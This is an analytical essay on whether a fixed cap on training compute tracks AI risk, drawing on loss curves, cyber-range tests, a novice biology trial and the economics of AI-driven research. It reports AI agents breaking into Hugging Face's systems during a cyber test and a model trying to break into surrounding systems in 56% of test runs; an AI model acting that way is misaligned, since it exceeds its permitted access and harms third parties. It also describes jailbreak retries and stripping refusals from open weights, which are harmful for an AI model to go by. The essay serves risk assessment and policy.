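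The difference between a chatbot and a model that solves open mathematics problems is about ten percentage points of average probability. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year before it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki says results suddenly began to arrive with that upgrade, and that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. The figures therefore match losses to abilities after the fact. They support the claim that lower loss brings new abilities, but they are little help in predicting which ability will come next or when.

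Pachocki also expects that, as loss nears the unknown floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The formula partly supports this. Near the floor, a given fall in raw loss removes a larger share of what is left, so it takes a larger multiple of compute or a bigger improvement in method. The next table shows how much compute it would take to reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window, if a were 0.1 and the recipe stayed the same.

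| Assumed floor | Compute needed | Time under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6x | 2 years |
| 0.3 | 5x | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 23x | 7 years |
| 0.6 | 315x | 12.5 years |

So the same observed gap in loss could take two years or twelve years to close. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because fitting the formula to real runs with a higher assumed floor would give a larger exponent. OpenAI could do this with its own smaller runs, but outsiders don't have the data.

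Pachocki's "larger leaps" may be large for each point of loss but ordinary for each multiple of compute. If ability rose by the same amount every time a model removed a fifth of its reducible loss, he would be right about leaps near the floor, but equal multiples of compute would still bring equal gains in ability, and a constant allowance would still be justified. The sudden arrival of the mathematics results is a more serious problem for a constant allowance. The fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 was half the size of the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Pachocki describes its effect as dramatic. But this is one case, in a field that OpenAI was watching closely, and there is no common scale for comparing solving open problems with learning to reason in writing.

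### How far the loss figures can be trusted

OpenAI's codebase makes sense as test data because it is private, so the company's models are unlikely to have seen it on the open web. OpenAI staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* call it their best held-out test. But it is still one company's code, and Pachocki himself says that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. Code is at least closely related to cyber offence. A model could become much better at predicting it without learning anything more about growing a virus, so a regulator worried about biology would also want the loss on scientific text.

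The figures also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 227.5. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 230 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the loss is 0.99 per token, and the model would seem to be only at the level of GPT-3.5. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they don't, they could understate progress between 2023 and 2025.

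That would matter for the shape of the whole curve, which bends sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of the 13 models, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. A small set can favour models whose training data happens to resemble its code. Still, a change of tokenizer in 2024 doesn't explain a drop that began in 2026, and Anthropic has since published its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies.

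Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between companies on OpenAI's data. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggests that companies report bits per byte in future. This measure divides the total error by the length of the raw text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Companies would also need test data that all of them can use and none of them has trained on. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

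### Gains that loss does not show

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and has nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart, but hardly anyone would call the two models similar in ability. OpenAI made most of the difference in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, the first long stage of predicting text. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning has taught models to reason at length before they answer, and Pachocki notes that this greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Kaplan makes the same point about Anthropic's curve, since its measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. He values loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

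Measures of ability and loss changed pace at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was falling very slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in METR's time horizons and two of the three other measures it examined. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted those three measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

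The companies also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a running thread begun in 2024, finds that the index's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's index scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have come from the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If that is right, a single change of method roughly doubled the rate of progress at each company, and OpenAI's change happened while its pretraining loss hardly moved.

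In the invented example of the last section, a better post-training method moves the whole risk curve towards today. A method worth 1 OOM of compute would raise the chance of success at the dangerous task from 0.03% to 1.8% without a larger training run. That size is realistic, since Heim and Koessler estimate that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. Even a cap that counted all training compute, not just pretraining, would leave out the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers a question.

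### The missing compute axis

To see how much risk one more multiple of compute adds, an analyst needs the compute and the ability of the same models. For the most capable models, only ability results are public. OpenAI's post gives losses without compute. Cotra and colleagues plot those losses against release dates, Kaplan plots Anthropic's loss against time, and Epoch AI does the same with its index. There seem to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, Grok 4, is from 2025.

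Dates can't be converted into compute by assuming the past growth rate of 5x a year, as OpenAI's own figures show. If compute grows steadily and the training recipe stays fixed, the formula predicts that loss will fall a little more slowly each year, but in 2026 it fell seven times as fast as before. At the newer rate, loss would drop from 0.82 to 0.76 in under five months. With an exponent of 0.1 and a floor between 0.3 and 0.5, compute alone would have to grow between three and eight times to produce that drop. Either OpenAI's largest runs grew very unevenly or its methods improved a lot at once.

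gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a mixture. On this reading, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw, a pseudonymous forum user, doesn't claim to know that this is true but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. Pachocki's account is similar. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to AI systems doing some of the work, although he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. For a regulator, the difference between these causes is important. A stored-up jump may not happen again soon, whereas a jump caused by better methods could continue under a cap that limits only physical compute.

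Analysts need estimates of training compute because version numbers are an unreliable guide to it. The *GPT 4.5* notes quote OpenAI staff as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for roughly 100 times more compute, which fits the estimated 68-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the convention is a poor guide to later models. If it applied to GPT-5.2, it would be hard to explain why that model's loss is so close to GPT-4's. Inferring compute from benchmark scores doesn't help either, because it assumes a relationship between compute and ability, which is what the analyst is trying to measure.

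Even exact compute figures would only partly show how closely dangerous abilities follow compute, because training recipes differ so much. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic says the run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $500,000. It then scaled up tenfold and says the result clearly beat every publicly available open base model on perplexity. These are Magic's claims about its own product, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed them. If they are even roughly right, two developers can reach the same loss with training runs 1.7 OOMs apart, which is eight and a half years of growth under a cap of 0.2 OOMs a year. Each developer would then need its own curve of risk against raw compute.

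Effective compute would put models on one curve, but calculating it requires information that companies guard closely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company did not let it examine how computing power was split between capabilities and safety work. METR also could not publish Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms, one of the numbers an outsider would need to convert physical compute into effective compute.

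When they can't use compute, analysts plot danger against an index of general ability. A regulator can learn little from this about how steeply danger rises, because distances on such an index are partly arbitrary. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. It makes a similar objection to loss. It also suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizons could come from a shared flaw in measurement, so neither confirms the other. Scores can also diverge from performance on practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses its own models, and finds that between June and October 2026 the length of real tasks the models completed 80% of the time grew far more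 slowly than the forecasts implied. Loss was falling at its fastest during those months, according to the fit by Cotra and colleagues.

The index's arbitrary scale would do no harm if someone also knew how much compute each point takes, but that information is missing. Suppose a model's success at some cyberattack doubles between index scores of 150 and 155. If those five points take twice the compute, success rises steeply with compute, and one year of ordinary growth in compute would be more than enough to double it. If they take 50 times the compute, the curve is gentle, even though the test results are the same. Stretching or squeezing the index changes how success relates to the index and how the index relates to compute, but not how success relates to compute.

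Developers could supply the data needed to check how closely dangerous abilities follow compute. They already plan large training runs using a series of smaller ones with the same recipe, so they could give each model in the series the same post-training, test it on dangerous tasks and report the results next to its compute. If every model failed at the whole task, every score would be zero, so testers would also have to score the separate steps.

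## Estimating how steeply risk rises in cyber offence and biology

Testers have measured AI models on whole simulated attacks in cyber offence and, less often, on real laboratory work in biology. These measurements don't include compute figures, but they give some idea of how steeply risk rises in each field. In cyber offence, one generation of models failed a difficult simulated attack every time, and the next generation completed it every time. In biology, a large laboratory trial found little sign that AI models helped beginners finish the work.

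### How developers word the thresholds

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is at the High level if it can develop working remote exploits for zero-days in well-defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". An exploit turns a software flaw into an attack, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

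Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The High level therefore includes models that only assist an attacker, whereas a Critical model can do the work alone. In the risk formula, a High model mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A Critical model could also raise the number of people who can try, because they no longer need the skill themselves.

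OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September it classified the model as Critical. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, the same rating, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

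The move from High to Critical took seven months, but the labels are a poor measure of how steeply risk rises. They turn a continuous rise into two jumps, and nobody has defined how far apart the jumps are. The seven months also can't be safely converted into a compute multiple, as OpenAI's loss figures showed.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers models that help more capable groups create novel weapons, which could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Evidence about beginners is therefore relevant to CB-1 but of very little use for assessing CB-2.

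### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The range is easier than many real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off alerts.

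Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 in later testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

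Average progress therefore rose by little more than a third between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, while completed attacks went from none to three in ten. This pattern is to be expected when a long task counts as complete only if every step succeeds. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of them, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the seven failures, barely more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos Preview may therefore have gained most of its advantage by getting past one or two hard steps near the middle, after which it could usually continue to the end. Opus 4.6's results also suggest that some steps were harder than others. If all the steps had been equally hard, a model that averaged 16 would have finished about two runs in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none.

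However, ten runs are too few to measure a slope. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 out of 10 would still appear more than a third of the time. Better evidence that the newer checkpoint was more capable is that it finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not complete.

AISI also found that models got further when they could use more tokens, and that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run. An attacker can therefore get a better result from the same model by letting it work for longer, and a cap on training compute does not prevent this.

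### From no completed runs to all of them

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described results on a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route to the target. Diario TI reports that experts at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route. AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

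Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every attempt. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several features that made the test easier than a real attack: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, one built-in Windows protection was off, and the network was small, with no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error cannot explain why it failed where its successors succeeded.

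But the tests may also understate what the models can do. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much a model would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### How much compute such a jump would need

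The logistic curve from the invented example gives the compute multiple needed for a jump of this size, depending on the width of the climb. The samples are small, so the true success rates may be less extreme than 0% and 100%. Eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a true rate as low as about 72%, and a short series of failures is consistent with a true rate of 10%. The table covers both a large jump and the smaller one that these samples allow.

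| Width of the climb | Compute multiple to go from 5% to 95% | Compute multiple to go from 10% to 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 OOM | 4x | 2x |
| 0.17 OOM | 10x | 3.4x |
| 0.34 OOM | 100x | 12x |
| 0.8 OOM | about 50,000x | about 330x |

Time horizons on a broad mixture of software tasks gave widths between 0.34 and 0.8 OOM. At those widths, GPT-6 Astra would have needed at least 12 times the compute of a model about two months older. That is hard to believe, since the 68-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took almost three years. The curve for a single task may be about twice as steep as the curve for the mixture, which would lower the smallest width to 0.17 OOM and the minimum compute multiple to 3.4.

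The curve for this attack may be much steeper than the average for software tasks. If its width is 0.1 OOM, the climb from 5% to 95% would take only about three years under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year. Alternatively, the curve may be gentler, and better training methods may have moved OpenAI's models along it quickly. In that case, a cap on raw compute might not have slowed the climb much. Better training methods may also explain much of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

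Models passed The Last Ones in April, Cooling Tower soon afterwards and Zero Energy with the September generation. The later steps probably add more harm than the earlier ones, because an organisation that has invested in strong controls to protect something valuable is a more damaging target than a weakly defended small company. This weakens one possible defence of a constant allowance, that the ranges resemble a row of similar thresholds, in which case equal multiples would add roughly equal risk.

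### Cheaper attempts and the problem of detection

Once a model succeeds on every attempt, its success rate can no longer show progress, but the cost per attempt can. According to Help Net Security, the median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with September's GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with November's GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for 23 runs of the earlier model or 59 of the later one. If money limits the number of attempts, risk keeps rising after the success rate has levelled off. This fits NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which judges that AI in general is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale.

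Scores on tests of single skills rose much less than the range results did. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that success rates rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra on network attack simulations, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes both models as already strong on many individual tasks. A regulator who looked only at these tests would have seen a modest improvement between two models that differed completely on Zero Energy.

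One skill, evasion (avoiding detection), hardly changed, with Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evasion could therefore limit the success of whole attacks on organisations where people monitor the systems. Zero Energy was not a proper test of this, because it had automated protection on its machines but no people responding to alerts. The curve for attacks on well-monitored organisations may still be in its flat part.

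Irregular also reports that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. The two findings may be compatible, since neither "hardened" nor "fully hardened" has an exact meaning. But the Critical threshold depends on the word "hardened", so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

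### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from the security agency NCSC New Zealand, notes that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which developers can fix and malicious actors can exploit. Defenders have some lasting advantages, because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it and one repair protects everyone who installs it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that AI can help defenders detect and investigate threats and automate their response.

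Defenders' main weakness is speed. Suppose attackers need seven days to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack, and a company takes ten days to install the patch, leaving it exposed for three days. If AI halves both times, exposure falls to a day and a half. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day while the company still takes ten, exposure triples to nine days.

The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy results was largely about this delay. It told organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days, to take systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that the advice was not new. He said the test did not prove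 that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

Some risk would remain even if attackers and defenders were perfectly balanced. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides can find flaws with comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and insiders. Defenders also need time to use their tools before attackers get the same ones. OpenAI has tried to provide that time by giving a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, and then a wider group for defensive work.

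Defence probably lowers the cyber risk curve for organisations that respond quickly and does much less for the rest, so the average curve across all organisations can stay steep as long as many of them are slow to respond.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Biology has nothing like AISI's ranges, because a model cannot carry out a whole biological attack inside a computer. Researchers instead have to test whether a model helps people do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025.

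A randomised trial gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave 76 people access to only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the work did not know who had used AI.

Of the people with AI, 4 out of 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 out of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This does not show that the models were useless, because far fewer people succeeded than the trial's designers had assumed (40.4% with AI and 18.8% without). At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

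After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%.

The benefit of AI was clearer in partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, although these stages are not independent evidence, since people who reach a late stage must have passed the earlier ones. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Similarly, in cyber offence, Opus 4.6 got through half of a long attack without ever finishing, but the next models did finish. Biology could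 follow the same path, or people could keep getting stuck at stages where an AI model can't help them. A single trial isn't enough to tell which will happen.

Telling them apart would take repeated trials with successive models. To detect a 1.42-fold increase from a starting point of 6.6% with 80% power (the usual standard), a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, about 20 times as many as this one had. Recording intermediate stages would reduce the number of people needed, as it reduces the number of attempts needed for simulated cyberattacks.

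### Hands, materials and intent

The models in the trial had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but much of what the participants lacked was practical skill, such as keeping samples uncontaminated or recognising healthy cells by sight. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also made frequent errors in the task that required the most precise design. People who used AI more did not do better, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell over the eight weeks.

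The trial also left out some obstacles an attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project, and simplified some of the work. They warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project by themselves. Participants were also paid and worked openly, whereas an attacker would have to work in secret but might have much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

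These obstacles flatten the curve by limiting the overall chance of success. Suppose, as an invented example, that better models raise the chance that a person plans the work correctly from 10% to 90%. If planning were the whole task, the chance of success would rise by 80 percentage points. But if the person must also do the practical work, with a 20% chance of success, and obtain materials and equipment, with a 10% chance, the overall chance rises only from 0.2% to 1.8%. That is the same ninefold increase in relative terms, but it adds only 1.6 percentage points. The number of people who want to cause such harm limits the total risk further.

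The ceiling can rise if AI starts to help with the obstacles. Hong and colleagues mention software that automates laboratory work and interfaces that could show beginners what to do. They also note that biology-specific AI tools have appeared since the trial, and that people will get better at using AI. They therefore doubt that their result estimates the worst case from the most advanced models.

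The result is even less informative about experts, on whom the trial has no data. A trained biologist knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and already has the practical skill that the participants lacked. Most of the obstacles that kept the curve low for beginners would therefore be gone, and better advice could translate more directly into success. But experts already know much of what a model can tell them, so a model might add little until it can solve problems that they cannot. The curve for experts could stay flat for longer than the one for beginners, then rise more steeply and end at the more severe harms covered by Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

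### Many small attacks or one very large one

Copying software costs almost nothing, so once a model can carry out a cyberattack, someone can run hundreds of copies at once against different targets, limited mainly by money and safeguards. Each attempt at a biological attack takes a person, a laboratory, materials and weeks of work. Another multiple of training compute can therefore greatly increase the number of cyberattacks, but it affects the number of biological attempts much less.

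But a successful attack may do more harm in biology than in cyber offence, because a disease can spread by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model leads to 1,000 extra cyberattacks a year, each costing $1 million, and raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion biological disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Each change adds $1 billion a year in expected harm. A regulator who watched only the success rates would see a large change in cyber offence and almost none in biology.

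Regulators would also learn about the two risks differently. Extra cyberattacks would show up in police and insurance records within months. AI-assisted attacks have already hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, The Jakarta Post reports. The extra biological risk would leave no trace in 999 years out of 1,000. A regulator can correct a mistaken cyber estimate from experience, but may learn that a biological estimate was too low only when a disaster happens. Physical obstacles in biology also slow defenders, since a new vaccine needs trials and factories. The lack of a measured steep stretch in biology is therefore less reassuring than it would be in cyber offence.

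### With safeguards on, off or removed

Of the two domains, only cyber offence has a measured steep rise, which AISI found on Zero Energy with safeguards off. OpenAI's released models refuse many of the requests that such an attack would need. In tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

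If those shares held in practice, the safeguards would make the jump much smaller. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate on an attack were 10% and Astra's were 100%, risk per attempt would rise tenfold without safeguards. With them, it would rise from 4.1% to 8.5%, or about twofold. But an attacker can try again. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten tries would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI tries to prevent this by monitoring conversations and applying stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. OpenAI's figures also come from its own tests, and a skilled attacker may find a method that works nearly every time.

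Refusals don't stop a model from causing harm without a malicious user, which OpenAI treats as a separate danger both during development and after release. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident. Developers often have to switch off such safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the steep curve without safeguards applies to some of their own work as well as to criminal use. Training can reduce this danger. In a test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

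In biology, filters would have made little difference at the level of ability that Hong and colleagues measured. Their participants used models without filters and gained only about 1.4-fold per task, so filters could have removed no more than that gain. Filters would matter much more for a model that gives experts real help, but no one has measured a curve for that case.

All of this assumes that the safeguards stay with the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, and remove its refusals by training it further. Haigh, citing AISI, puts such models four to six months behind the most advanced closed ones and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If so, safeguards on closed models would delay the steep rise in risk from cyber offence by some months, which would help mainly if defenders used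 that time to repair their systems.

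## Estimating how steeply risk rises when AI does AI research

Unlike a model that can break into a company's network, which is dangerous in itself, a model that can do AI research is dangerous mainly because of the models it helps create. Its developer can use it to find better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model may find better methods still. AI research therefore moves developers faster along the harm curves for areas such as cyber offence and biology, and has no harm curve of its own.

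If x stands for effective compute, a step of size m adds risk R(x + m) − R(x). R rises when models pass a threshold in cyber offence, whereas m grows when they pass one in AI research, because each year's step then includes more algorithmic progress. A cap on physical compute limits only part of that step.

### The same cap before and after a speed-up

Suppose that training compute grows 3x a year and that algorithms also improve 3x a year, so that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 9x a year. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, developers make two years of progress in one, and because the gains multiply, algorithms improve 9x a year. If training compute still grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 27x a year. To keep it at 9x, a regulator would have to allow no growth in training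 compute.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Algorithmic gain in a year | Growth in effective compute if compute grows 3x | Growth in compute that would keep effective compute at 9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3x | 9x | 3x |
| 1.3 times normal | 4.2x | 12.5x | 2.2x |
| 1.5 times normal | 5.2x | 16x | 1.7x |
| 2 times normal | 9x | 27x | 1x (no growth) |
| 3 times normal | 27x | 81x | 0.33x |

Under a strict cap, the regulator has even less compute growth to cut if algorithms speed up. A cap of 0.2 OOM a year lets compute grow only 1.6x annually, so algorithms already supply most of the growth in effective compute. Doubling their pace would raise that growth from 4.8x to 14x a year, and to offset the increase the regulator would have to cut the size of the largest runs by nearly half every year. In the invented example with a threshold 2 OOMs away, developers would reach the halfway point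 in 21 months instead of three years. The chance of success would climb from 5% to 95% in 15 months instead of 26, leaving defenders much less time to adapt. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues suggest letting developers use only older models for AI research.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

A regulator could deal with a one-time doubling in the speed of AI progress by tightening the cap once. A speed-up that keeps growing would be harder to deal with. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when that would happen. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute.

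The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that a constant rate of progress takes ever more research effort. AI could overcome this if each improvement in the models added research effort faster than the remaining problems got harder. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as three numbers multiplied together:

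return to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first, the return to research, is how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for rising difficulty. The second is how much research effort rises as models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable models become as algorithms improve.

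If the product is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, which adds up to 2%. Feedback of that strength eventually doubles the growth that comes from adding people and chips, but progress slows down if their numbers stop growing. If the product is 1.2, each round is larger than the last, and progress speeds up even with the same staff and computers.

When the product is below 1, feedback makes a cap on compute more effective, because a smaller model also contributes less to research. With a product of 0.5, each OOM of compute growth that a cap prevents eventually reduces effective compute by two OOMs. If the product is above 1, progress would keep speeding up even if compute were frozen, until something else ran short.

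### An estimate of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the numbers in the condition. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have been about 3x a year, so the ratio is about 1. They base the third number on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in training compute has been associated with a gain of about 15 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

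There is almost no evidence on how much each additional index point raises research productivity, so they calculate how large the increase would have to be for the condition to hold. Each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so the condition would hold if adopting it had raised Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

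Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with what engineers report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They put the product at about 0.6, which would still more than double the pace of progress in the long run.

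The gap between 9% and 15% is not large enough to be comfortable, and plausible changes to the inputs move both figures.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, which is one of several inputs to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third and everything else stays fixed, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, which is about 3% a point.

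But an average also hides the trend. If research became 3% more productive with each of the first eight points and 15% more with each of the last eight, productivity would still rise just under fourfold in total, and the latest models would already be at the threshold.

The 15% depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, for which the paper lists very different estimates.

| Estimated algorithmic progress a year | Productivity gain needed per index point |
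|---|---|
| 2.5x (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 18% |
| 3x (pretraining, the figure in the calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 7% |

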